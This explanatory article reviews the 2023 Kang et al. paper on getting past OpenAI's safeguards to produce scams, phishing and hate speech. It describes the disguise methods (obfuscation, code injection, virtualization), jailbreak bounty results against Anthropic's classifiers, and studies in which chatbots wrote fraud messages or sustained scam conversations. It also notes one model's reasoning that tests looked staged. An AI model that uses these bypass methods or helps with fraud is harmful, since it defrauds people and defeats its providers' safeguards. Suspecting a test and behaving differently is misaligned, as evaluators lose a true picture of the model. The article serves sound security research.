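# "Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs": the 2023 paper by Kang and colleagues on misuse of language models

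## What did the paper study, and what did OpenAI's safeguards stop?

*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (2023) is a computer-security paper about the misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wrote it with Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, and four Stanford researchers: Xuechen Li, Carlos Guestrin, Matei Zaharia and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They argue that the training that made these models useful to ordinary customers also made them useful to scammers and propagandists, and that the companies selling access would struggle to keep such people out.

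A language model is first trained to continue text, so it may respond to a request by adding another request instead of carrying out the first. Developers therefore train it further, often on examples of requests and good replies, until it does what the user asks. This makes it an instruction-following model, a type made famous by ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Kang and colleagues think this extra training makes a model behave more like a computer program, and they base their attacks on that comparison.

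Dual use means using a technology made for ordinary purposes to do harm. Before ChatGPT, researchers had already explored how GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, older OpenAI models without the extra training, could produce disinformation and extremist text. By 2023, the models had become much better at following instructions, and the companies had put up defences.

The paper's setting is a commercial one. An API provider runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. The customer sends in a prompt and gets text back, and sees nothing of the checks in between. Some customers want text for harmful ends, usually for money, though the authors also have in mind governments that flood a discussion with planted comments. The provider can hunt for such customers by hand and ban them. Kang and colleagues leave that aside and study three safeguards that work on the text itself. An input filter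 checks the customer's request, and an output filter checks the model's text before the customer receives it. The remaining safeguard is in the model, which the provider trains to meet a malicious request with a refusal: a reply that declines or gives nothing useful. (The authors call this a "useless generation", a clumsier term but in one way a better one, since a reply can be useless to a criminal without openly declining anything.)

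"Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs" examines whether a customer can write prompts that get past all of these safeguards, and whether doing so would be profitable. A flaw in a filter matters little if nobody gains from it, but if a scam email costs less from a model than from a person, someone will keep looking for new flaws after every fix.

Kang and colleagues studied these questions using one provider, OpenAI. They chose it because it sold access to its models, those models were among the best available, and it claimed state-of-the-art defences against misuse. They reported their findings to the company on 3 January 2023, and it replied on 9 January that it was aware of the issues. The paper went online on 11 February, and a month later New Scientist's *ChatGPT Can Be Made to Write Scam Emails* (2023) brought it to a wider public. Kang and colleagues also presented *Exploiting Programmatic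 Behavior of LLMs* as a talk at a 2023 workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The final version, Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), came out with the IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops of May 2024. Its abstract states that machine-written scams are 125 to 500 times cheaper than human effort, a stronger claim than the 2023 abstract's, which described their cost as "likely lower".

Kang and colleagues printed some example prompts but withheld the full set because they feared misuse, offering it instead to researchers who wanted to repeat the work. After the disclosure, OpenAI changed its models so that many of the exact prompts stopped working, although the researchers found that modified versions still worked. The results therefore describe one company's defences around the turn of 2023, and nobody can now rerun the test on the system as it was then.

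### The 25 scenarios

Kang and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each of five kinds of harmful text. The hate speech scenarios targeted Jews, African-Americans, Mexican immigrants, gay people and transgender people. The conspiracy theories ranged from stolen elections to the claim that Senator Ted Cruz is the Zodiac killer. The paper uses "phishing" to mean trying to get personal information from the reader, for example through a fake charity or census, and "scam" to mean trying to get money directly, for example by posing as a boss who urgently needs a gift card. The fifth kind was astroturfing, which is fake praise from supposedly ordinary customers, here for products such as diet aids and skin cream.

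Kang and colleagues first submitted each scenario as a plain, undisguised request. They counted a request as passing only if it triggered none of the three safeguards.

| Kind of text | Plain requests that passed |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Phishing | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Scams | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Fake product praise | 5 of 5 (100%) |

OpenAI's safeguards never stopped 13 of the 25 scenarios. Kang and colleagues then disguised the requests in three ways, and each way got at least 11 of the 12 blocked scenarios through.

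The introduction to "Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs" highlights a 100% success rate for attacks against OpenAI's defences, on content that includes hate speech, phishing and scams. For hate speech, the attacks raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The result means little for scams, because plain requests also succeeded 100% of the time, so there were no safeguards to defeat. In January 2023, a scammer who wanted a letter about lottery winnings could simply ask for one.

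Nothing stopped these requests, possibly because OpenAI did not count scams and fake product praise as malicious uses, as Kang and colleagues suggest. They may be right, but they do not consider another explanation, which is that a filter cannot identify this kind of fraud from the text alone. The wording of hate speech is itself objectionable, so a filter can learn to recognize it, but an email offering a fake investment can read just like one offering a real investment. The phishing result does not settle which explanation is right. The paper does not report which two of the five phishing scenarios OpenAI's safeguards stopped, but one of the five concerned COVID-19 relief money, and COVID-19 misinformation was among the filters' targets. If that scenario was one of the two, the filters may have responded to its subject rather than to the fraud.

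In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, as quoted by Reuters (2025), OpenAI conceded that the model was useful for "drafting phishing emails" and described training models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests.

The 25 scenarios are weak evidence about any one kind of text. If 70% of all plain scam requests would have passed, five out of five would still pass about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Likewise, a defence that let through 30% of hate speech would have a one-in-six chance of blocking all five requests. The evidence for a difference between kinds of text is much stronger. All ten requests for hate speech and conspiracy theories were blocked, while all ten for scams and product praise passed, and chance does not explain that difference.

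Kang and colleagues found each prompt in fewer than ten attempts, so the attack percentages show that a working prompt was easy to find, not how often a first try would work. They also wrote working prompts for every scam on the US government's list of common scams, which makes it less likely that they happened to choose five easy cases. But all of these results come from one provider's models in one winter, so they don't show how other companies' models would have done.

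### Plain requests in 2025 and 2026

In an early consumer test, *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams?*, Ramsey got scam messages from both ChatGPT and Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called. The big providers' chatbots now mostly refuse requests that are open about the fraud, but they are far less reliable at refusing requests that describe a fraud without calling it one.

In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reported on six chatbots that its journalists had asked for emails to defraud elderly people. ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly refused when the request made the purpose clear. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, wrote a fake charity appeal when simply asked, but warned against using it in the real world. Gemini also complied with one bluntly worded request, "for educational purposes only", and Google retrained it after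 hearing from the reporters. All the chatbots complied at some point in the testing after mild pressure or a simple pretext, and the same request could be refused in one session and fulfilled in the next. Grok refused to write a message to cheat pensioners out of their life savings, then wrote it a few minutes later in a new chat.

By then the makers had safeguards against this. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described to Reuters the same arrangement that Kang and colleagues had studied: filters on the input, training in the model itself and filters on the output. He called the built-in defences "deeply imperfect", explaining that a company that blocks too many honest requests loses customers to one that blocks fewer.

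Journalists' informal tests don't measure how often models refuse, but the UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft, in conversations of twelve requests each. An automated grader scored how usable each reply was to a criminal, from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that does the job nearly unaided). Of some 20,000 replies, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 (ready-to-use material) or higher. These totals include requests with an innocent-sounding purpose, which got more help, and two models whose safety training someone had deliberately undone. Ordinary models gave less help than this when requests were openly criminal.

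The 2023 pattern also appears faintly in the results for openly criminal requests. The average score was 1.17 for identity theft, where many of the requests were technical, 1.46 for romance scams and 1.62 for impersonating bosses. Models still refused most of the time, but slightly less often when the harmful output was a persuasive message. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the blurred line between legitimate and harmful requests for such messages.

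Input and output filters need a provider to run them. When a developer publishes a model's files, as the makers of "open-weight" models do, anyone can run the model themselves, and training is the only one of the three safeguards left. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) ran eight such models offline on 800 phishing requests, some blunt and some disguised. The share of email requests that produced usable phishing text ranged from 4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 97.5% for Vicuna 13B. Microsoft's Phi-3 14B missed fewer than 1% of phishing requests when used as a classifier, yet it wrote usable phishing text for 89% of the email ones, so a model can apparently be able to label a request as phishing and still carry it out. Llama 3.1, the strictest model, wrongly labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as phishing. All eight models are small, and most were old by 2026,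 so the figures are a poor guide to the newest open-weight models.

The most recent test covers current models, and its results are the least comforting. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), by a researcher at the security company F-Secure, tested whether a model would carry on a whole scam conversation, not merely draft the opening message. In the scam, a common one, a seller offers free furniture online, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire gave ten models plain instructions to play the seller, with no trick to get round their training, and had each model play the buyer as well. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance. Eight of the ten models went along in almost every conversation. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations, about a year after an earlier Grok had written the charity appeal for Reuters. The other nine models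 refused outright in only 13 of 1,080 conversations.

This result is compatible with the high refusal rates that Mai and colleagues found, because Squire's instructions never use the word "scam" and a model could take the seller for an honest one. The models did so in some of their written reasoning. But that doesn't excuse every case. In 133 conversations, the buyer paid after the seller had treated the exchange as a possible scam in its own reasoning or messages. The payment rates don't show how often people would pay, because the buyers were models told to want the furniture.

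Squire also found that counting refusals gives the wrong picture of which models are safe. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused outright in only 3 of its 120 conversations and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused, so the two look similar by that measure. But in 88 conversations Opus dropped the demand for advance payment and let the buyer pay on delivery, so it took money in only 25, while the OpenAI model took money in 90. Opus's good record may be partly due to suspicion, since in 38 conversations its reasoning showed signs that it thought the situation was staged.

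## Why would following instructions make a model harder to guard?

Kang and colleagues trace the difficulty to four abilities of models like ChatGPT. An instruction-following model can store text under a name, join pieces of text, carry out steps in order, and choose its next step based on a condition, which is called branching. Programmers build ordinary software from the same operations.

In the paper's example of branching, the prompt stores the phrase "the price of eggs" and tells the model to check whether it contains the word "eggs". If it does, the model should write a Reddit post on the subject, and otherwise it should write a Twitter thread on inflation. The request is harmless, but it is a small program in English, and a reader has to work through it to know which text the model should write.

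Working out what a program will do takes a second if it has two branches. If it has hundreds of steps, each depending on the last, there may be no quicker way than to carry them all out. In general, the only sure way to learn what a complex program will do is to run it, and Kang and colleagues think the same is true of complex prompts. An input filter has to judge a prompt before the model runs, so they say only that this "suggests" a limit on what such a filter can stop.

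Kang and colleagues compare the model's abilities to the raw material of return-oriented programming, a technique for attacking computers that block code brought in by an intruder. The intruder takes control of the order in which the machine carries out instructions, then chains together fragments of code already in its memory, called gadgets. Each gadget is harmless on its own, but the chain does damage. A language model's four abilities resemble gadgets because each is useful to honest customers, and a developer can't remove them without making the product worse. The analogy is loose in one respect, because return-oriented programming starts from a fixable bug that lets the intruder seize control, while a customer who gives instructions to an instruction-following model is using it as its makers intended.

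The three disguises in the 25-scenario test are named after attacks on ordinary software: obfuscation, code injection and virtualization. Obfuscation needs none of the four abilities, yet it got all twelve blocked scenarios past OpenAI's filters. So the test doesn't show that the filters failed because of program-like behaviour. They may simply have been poor.

### Does the halting problem apply?

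Kang and colleagues appeal to the halting problem for a formal version of their claim. The problem is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The algorithm would be wrong about that program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

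The theorem is about programs with unlimited time and memory, and a commercial language model has neither. The provider limits the length of the prompt and of the reply, so every run stops. The provider can therefore always find out what a prompt will produce by running the model, which it has to do anyway to serve the customer. An output filter only has to judge text that already exists. That can be hard, but the halting problem has no bearing on it.

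Even an input filter needn't be right in every case. Undecidability rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and passes every harmless one, but a filter could still block whatever it can't confirm to be harmless. Many programming languages have used this approach for decades. A checker looks for certain errors before a program runs and rejects some programs that would have run correctly, which programmers accept. An input filter of this kind would also block some harmless programs, and how many of these false alarms customers would tolerate is an empirical question.

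Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made the argument more exact. They treat the attacks of Kang and colleagues as special cases of a general limit, and use Rice's theorem in place of the halting problem. The theorem concerns what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, and shows that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. "Does only what the provider permits" is such a behaviour, so no filter can sort all programs correctly into permitted and forbidden.

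Glukhov and colleagues also state a caveat missing from the earlier paper, that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" because real inputs, outputs and memories are bounded. They still consider the theorem a useful guide and point to malware detection, where defenders struggle to work out what a program does when its author is trying to hide it. That seems right, but antivirus software is worth running even though it is imperfect. Rice's theorem also isn't needed to explain why scam emails are hard to filter. They aren't programs, and they are hard to filter because they can read like honest emails.

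Their second theorem does cover texts of limited length. If a filter reads only the output and can't know how the user will interpret it, any text might carry a forbidden meaning, so the filter must allow everything or block everything. The proof assumes a model that follows instructions without error, and they concede that existing models may not do so. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on controlling who has access and monitoring what users do.

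### A limit on fast filters

When every run has a time limit, the amount of computation a filter needs matters more than whether the problem is decidable. A provider wants a filter that uses much less computation than the model and still catches prompts that would lead it to produce harmful output. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such input filter exists. Their result is a better formal successor to the 2023 argument than Rice's theorem because it applies to machines with limited time.

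The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. The classic kind starts with a number *n*, the product of two large secret primes *p* and *q*, and a random number *r*. The solution is the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2*ᵗ* is divided by *n*. Without the primes, the only known method is to start with *r* and then square and take the remainder *t* times in a row. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Somebody who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent 2*ᵗ* to its remainder modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and then finish quickly. If *t* is a billion and *n* has 2,048 binary digits, this shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications instead of a billion. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists without the primes, so the theorem holds only if time-lock puzzles exist.

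In the proof, a prompt contains a harmful instruction hidden in a puzzle. The model can run long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter can't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something among them, and that the filter lets nearly all of them through, since otherwise it could just refuse everything. The filter can't inspect the model's internal workings, and it must be much faster than the model. The speed assumption is realistic. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, give the example of Meta's filter Llama Guard 4, which is far smaller than models like GPT-5. A provider would also have little reason to build a separate filter as capable as the model, because it could use that filter in place of the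 model.

The proof's weak point is that it concerns a specially built model rather than an existing chatbot. Ball and colleagues start from any model and build another around it, which looks for a puzzle in each prompt, solves it and obeys the instructions it finds. They admit that this behaviour is "contrived". Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) conclude in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, that the theorem doesn't show that any particular deployed model is open to attack, and doesn't rule out a filter that protects one fixed, honestly trained model.

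Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body such as a regulator may have to filter models it can't inspect, so it needs a filter that works on any model, and a single counterexample shows that no fast filter does. This is a good argument for letting auditors see inside models, which Ball and colleagues also want. But they also conclude that external filters can't achieve safety, which follows only if safety means a guarantee covering every possible model. The theorem doesn't settle whether an external filter could make misuse of one particular model rare and expensive.

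They also have a theorem about output filters, which covers even filters that run for longer than the model. But it assumes that the harm in a text is very hard to recognize. They say that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Their example of harm that is hard to recognize is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain clients.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

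The most detailed experimental figures on how well filters work against real people come from Anthropic, and they concern weapons rather than scams.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built an input filter and an output filter from smaller language models. They wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate examples of both, and trained the filters on them. After every token, the output filter estimates how likely the whole reply is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate is too high. The input filter also catches requests meant to get around the output filter.

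They tested the system on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, using chemical-weapons questions and attempts they had kept out of the training data. The system refused more than 95% of these, compared with 14% for the model without the filters. But it also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this design had a weakness, because some harmful replies look harmless to a filter that checks them without the request. They replaced the pair of filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request. This worked better but took more compute, so they added a first check that takes little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges on to a more demanding one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For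 Gemini* (2026) cites a 2001 system for recognizing objects in images that used the same two-stage design. In the final version of the exchange classifier, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from numbers the model has already computed while writing its reply.

Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack each version. They counted a breach as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

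| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its extra computing at about 1%. It refuses one request in 2,000, and some of those requests may have deserved refusal, so the rate of false alarms is at most one in 2,000.

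The gain in security is less certain. Attackers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, also found methods that worked across the questions against the version that runs a low-compute classifier first. The bounty results may therefore understate what a determined attacker can do.

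The theorem of Ball and colleagues applies to fast filters that have no access to the model's internal state. The probe is also very fast, but it reads that state after the model has done the difficult computation. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an effective probe, though there is no guarantee that the probe will find the information it needs.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, go further and have the model assess its own conversations. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, does this after each reply. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms in 1% of cases. That rate would be too high for a filter that cuts customers off, but this check comes after the reply and helps staff decide what to review. Zhang and colleagues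 expect the assessments to improve as models do. But a model that an attacker has already fooled may not be the best judge of what happened.

Anthropic also blocks doubtful cases on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of cybersecurity requests that its filters block even though they are probably harmless. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the filters, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding work. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained filter cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in August, though virology and toxicology questions that might serve either medicine or weapons still trigger it.

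A blocked request to Fable 5 usually goes to a weaker model, so a false alarm inconveniences the customer less than a refusal would. Even so, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. The figure of one request in 2,000 came from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with filters for weapons questions only, so it doesn't show how much strict filters would affect users of a more capable model. Outside measurements are only starting to appear. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

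None of these block rates covers scam emails. Anthropic lists fraud and scams without malware among the topics outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. It adds only that separate filters cover some of those topics.

### Defences without exceptions

Kang and colleagues wanted future work to go beyond a high block rate and provide "unconditional defenses" under a stated threat model. A threat model sets out what the attacker can do, and an unconditional defence works against every attack within those limits, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Computer security has tools that aim at this. A sandbox, for instance, restricts what a program can reach. It doesn't need to predict what the program will do, so the halting problem never comes up. The same approach can help when a language model operates other software, but it does little for a provider that sells text, because a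 scam email does its harm when somebody reads it.

A proved guarantee does exist for the simpler task of sorting inputs, such as road signs, into categories. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 defence by Shafi Goldwasser, who also co-authored the filtering theorem, and three colleagues. With this defence, the classifying program checks each new input by searching for two rules that both fit all its training examples but disagree about that input. If it finds such a pair, it answers "I don't know". With enough examples, it will rarely decline an ordinary input or misjudge a hostile one.

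The proof assumes that the correct rule is among those the program considers, but nobody has a set of rules sure to contain the correct test for a scam.

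## How convincing were the scam emails?

Getting a prompt past every filter doesn't help a scammer if the resulting email fools nobody. Kang and colleagues' disguised prompts were unnatural, and having to decipher them might make a model write worse emails. They therefore had people score the emails in two experiments.

In their first test, Kang and colleagues picked five scams at random: fake concert tickets, COVID-19 relief money, an investment, an adviser's request for a gift card, and lottery winnings. Five models wrote ten emails for each scam. The researchers answered as a sceptical recipient, following the US government's advice on avoiding scams, and had the models write the scammer's reply. Three labellers scored each email from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was and, separately, for logical consistency.

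| Model | Type | First email | Reply to the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Large, instruction-following | 4.42 ± 0.11 | 4.43 ± 0.11 |
| text-davinci-003 | Large, instruction-following | 4.31 ± 0.11 | 4.09 ± 0.13 |
| text-ada-001 | Small, instruction-following | 2.26 ± 0.14 | 1.97 ± 0.13 |
| GPT2-XL | Small, without the extra training | 1.94 ± 0.13 | 1.64 ± 0.12 |
| davinci (the original GPT-3) | Large, without the extra training | 1.66 ± 0.12 | 1.78 ± 0.12 |

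The number after each ± is the standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the average. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and a gap smaller than about twice that could easily be luck. ChatGPT's lead over text-davinci-003 on first emails is 0.11, with a standard error of 0.16, so it is no evidence that ChatGPT was better. Its lead on replies is 0.34, about twice the standard error, so that result is borderline. The gap of 2.05 between text-davinci-003 and text-ada-001 on first emails is more than eleven times its standard error, which is too large to be luck.

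These scores suggest that a model needed both size and instruction training to write a good scam. On first emails, the small model with instruction training scored 0.32 higher than GPT2-XL, and the large model without it scored 0.28 lower. Text-davinci-003, which had both, scored 4.31, whereas it would have scored about 1.98 if the two effects simply added up.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, though. Text-davinci-003 was newer than text-ada-001 and OpenAI had trained it differently, so part of the jump may come from better training. Kang and colleagues also varied the prompts slightly so that no model would return an empty email.

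The low scores mostly reflect models that failed to write a scam at all. In the examples that Kang and colleagues printed, GPT2-XL continued the text of the request instead of fulfilling it, ending with "Who can I ask for tickets?" Text-ada-001 wrote that the victim couldn't have the tickets, and signed the email "The Taylor Swift Appreciative Linen". ChatGPT's email was fluent and coherent, although it left the placeholder "[Your Name]" for the signature. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the newer models could do the task and the older ones mostly couldn't, but much weaker evidence about how many people the newer models' emails would fool.

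### Emails tailored to a person

The second experiment tested whether the models could adapt a scam to its victim. Kang and colleagues invented five people and chose each one's gender, age range and trouble at random. The troubles were bail, medical debt, college debt, a car accident and a death in the family. Each model wrote ten investment scam emails for each person, and three labellers again scored every email.

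ChatGPT averaged 4.26 for personalization and text-davinci-003 averaged 3.83. The gap is nearly three times its standard error, so ChatGPT was probably better at personalizing emails. The other three models scored between 2.04 and 2.40.

The labellers scored these emails for convincingness, consistency and fluency as well as personalization, and no model's four averages differ by more than 0.28. Such close averages are suspicious, because an email can be fluent without being personal. The labellers may have formed one overall impression of each email and given it similar scores on every scale. If so, the personalization scores partly measure general quality.

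Kang and colleagues say targeted scams could be a more severe threat than generic ones, but their experiment can't support that. It had no untailored emails for comparison, and no labeller received an email about their own debts. The prompts also gave the models personal details that a real scammer would have to find first.

Neither experiment included emails written by people, so a score of 4.42 doesn't show whether ChatGPT wrote better or worse scams than a human scammer. Neither compared disguised prompts with plain ones either, so the disguises may have lowered the emails' quality, though evidently not enough to ruin them. The labellers knew they were rating text, and nobody in either experiment was deceived or lost money. Someone asked to judge an email reads it more carefully than someone clearing an inbox, but also risks nothing by calling it convincing.

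### Later rating studies

A later pilot study supplied the missing comparison with human writers. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), Francia, Hansen and colleagues had GPT-4 and people write phishing text messages for targets who had agreed to take part, and the targets then judged the messages. In *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing up to 2026, Chen, Wu and colleagues report that the AI messages were more persuasive and that people were poor at telling which messages a human had written.

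*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a comparison of AI-written phishing emails with 35 real ones from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's collection. One group of people saw three AI-written phishing emails among harmless ones, and another group saw three of the real ones. According to Chen and colleagues, people were less suspicious of the AI-written emails. The test fairly compares AI-written emails with what criminals send, but not with the best that a skilled human could write.

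The most informative of these studies on personalization used participants' real details. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues recruited 180 working Americans, who supplied their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote phishing emails using four increasing amounts of this information. Each increase added only 2.4 points to a convincingness score out of 100, but it raised by 28% the odds that a participant would choose to open the link. From the least information to the most, the score rose by about 7 points and the odds roughly doubled. A small change in ratings can therefore accompany a large change in what people say they would do.

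More detail didn't always make an email more convincing. Participants trusted details that matched their role and routine, but details that were wrong, vague or out of place in an email made them suspicious. The 2023 experiment couldn't have shown this because it used invented people, so no labeller could have spotted a mistake.

All the participants knew the emails were phishing. Francia and colleagues chose this design because the alternative was to send highly personal deceptive messages to real workplaces. The ethical concern is reasonable, but it means the easiest studies to run are also the least informative about real victims. Chen and colleagues warn against treating convincing text as evidence of effective phishing, and found that relatively few studies measure clicks, disclosed information or payments.

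### What people clicked on

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, a study by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues that appeared in February 2026, did measure clicks. The researchers sent emails to 101 people and recorded who followed the link. They recruited participants through flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", but they didn't know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers were tracking clicks.

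Heiding and colleagues divided participants at random into four groups. The control group got an ordinary spam email about a research workshop. Another group got an email the researchers wrote themselves, using published advice on persuasion. For the remaining two groups, an automated tool searched the web for each person and built a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on it. In one of these groups, two of the researchers checked each profile and email and corrected them where necessary.

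| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% (3 of 26) |
| Written by human experts | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Fully automated AI | 54% (14 of 26) |
| AI with human help | 56% (14 of 25) |

(Apart from the experts' 13 of 24, the counts are worked out from the reported percentages.)

The automated emails clearly did better than ordinary phishing, with 14 clicks against 3. Even with groups this small, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The profiles seem to have helped, since about 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said the personal content made them trust the email. But the ordinary phishing emails were a weak comparison. Email services had blocked earlier versions, so the researchers toned them down until they got through.

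The tie between AI and human experts is much less certain. With about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link also mistakenly extended over all the remaining text. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The numbers are too small to show that the mistake caused the extra clicks, but they make the exact tie at 54% look like a coincidence.

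A bigger problem is that the experts wrote one email about a cross-disciplinary research project and sent it to everyone in their group, changing little more than the name, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The result suggests that an AI tailoring every message can match a good human mass mailing to a narrow audience, but it doesn't show that the AI can match an expert who researches each victim.

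Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, made that comparison in a far larger experiment, with 7,741 people at a university. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, and it made little difference whether a person or a model had written them. Emails personalized by a model got clicks from 10.0%, and emails the researchers personalized by hand got clicks from 24.2%. The researchers personalized emails by hand only for a randomly selected set of recipients, but even with just a hundred recipients, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, which is smaller than the 14-point gap.

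The AI was at a disadvantage here because Czybik and colleagues used only freely available models running on their own machines, and gave them only the first five search results for each email address. They regard the 10.0% as a conservative lower bound, so their experiment doesn't show that the best commercial models were worse than people. But it is a strong reason not to treat the tie in the smaller experiment as settled. It also shows how much click rates depend on the setting. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up to receive emails and were presumably expecting them, which may be why more than half clicked.

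Both experiments used models that are now old or were never the strongest available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the 54% probably understates what a current model could achieve if it agreed to write the email. Newer models also seem to write more effective scam emails than older ones. Czybik and colleagues summarize an experiment that Heiding and other colleagues ran with GPT-4 and 112 participants, in which AI-written emails reached click rates of up to 44%, while the best human-written ones reached 79%.

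Language models could sometimes detect scam emails that fooled people. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious each email was, it flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails from their experiment, including those it had written itself. GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, though a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%. Claude often cited the sender's address as its reason, and the sender was also the most common reason for suspicion among the human participants. A filter at the recipient's end has access to that address, unlike the company whose model generated the text.

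### From a click to a loss

A click is better evidence than a rating because the recipient doesn't know they are being tested and so has no reason to please the researcher. To get a click, the email also has to get noticed among others and seem worth acting on. A recipient might never open an email that a labeller scored highly, or might be in a hurry and fall for one that a labeller found clumsy.

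But in most of these scams, a click alone does the victim little harm. The victim still has to hand over a password, a card number or money, and may become suspicious first. Heiding and colleagues' links led to a survey about the study, so they couldn't measure how many people would have gone that far. Czybik and colleagues describe clicks as a measure of "initial user engagement". Companies that train their staff with simulated phishing face the same problem. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports counting how often staff leak login details and how often they alert the security team, not just how often they click.

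The ticket scam that Kang and colleagues printed asked the victim to send card details by email and contained no link. Sending card details is a bigger step than clicking a link, and none of these experiments measured it. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payment, so they used a rate from ordinary online marketing in their profit model.

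## Was it cheaper than paying people, and has it replaced them?

Kang and colleagues estimated that a model could write a scam email for $0.0064 to $0.016, while paying a person to write one would cost about $0.10. The human figure is rough. They took the lowest hourly wage in a 2007 report on call centres, $1.24, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.80. They had no data on how long a tailored scam email takes to write, so they used the median length of a call-centre call, 3 minutes and 20 seconds. At the adjusted wage, that much time costs about $0.10.

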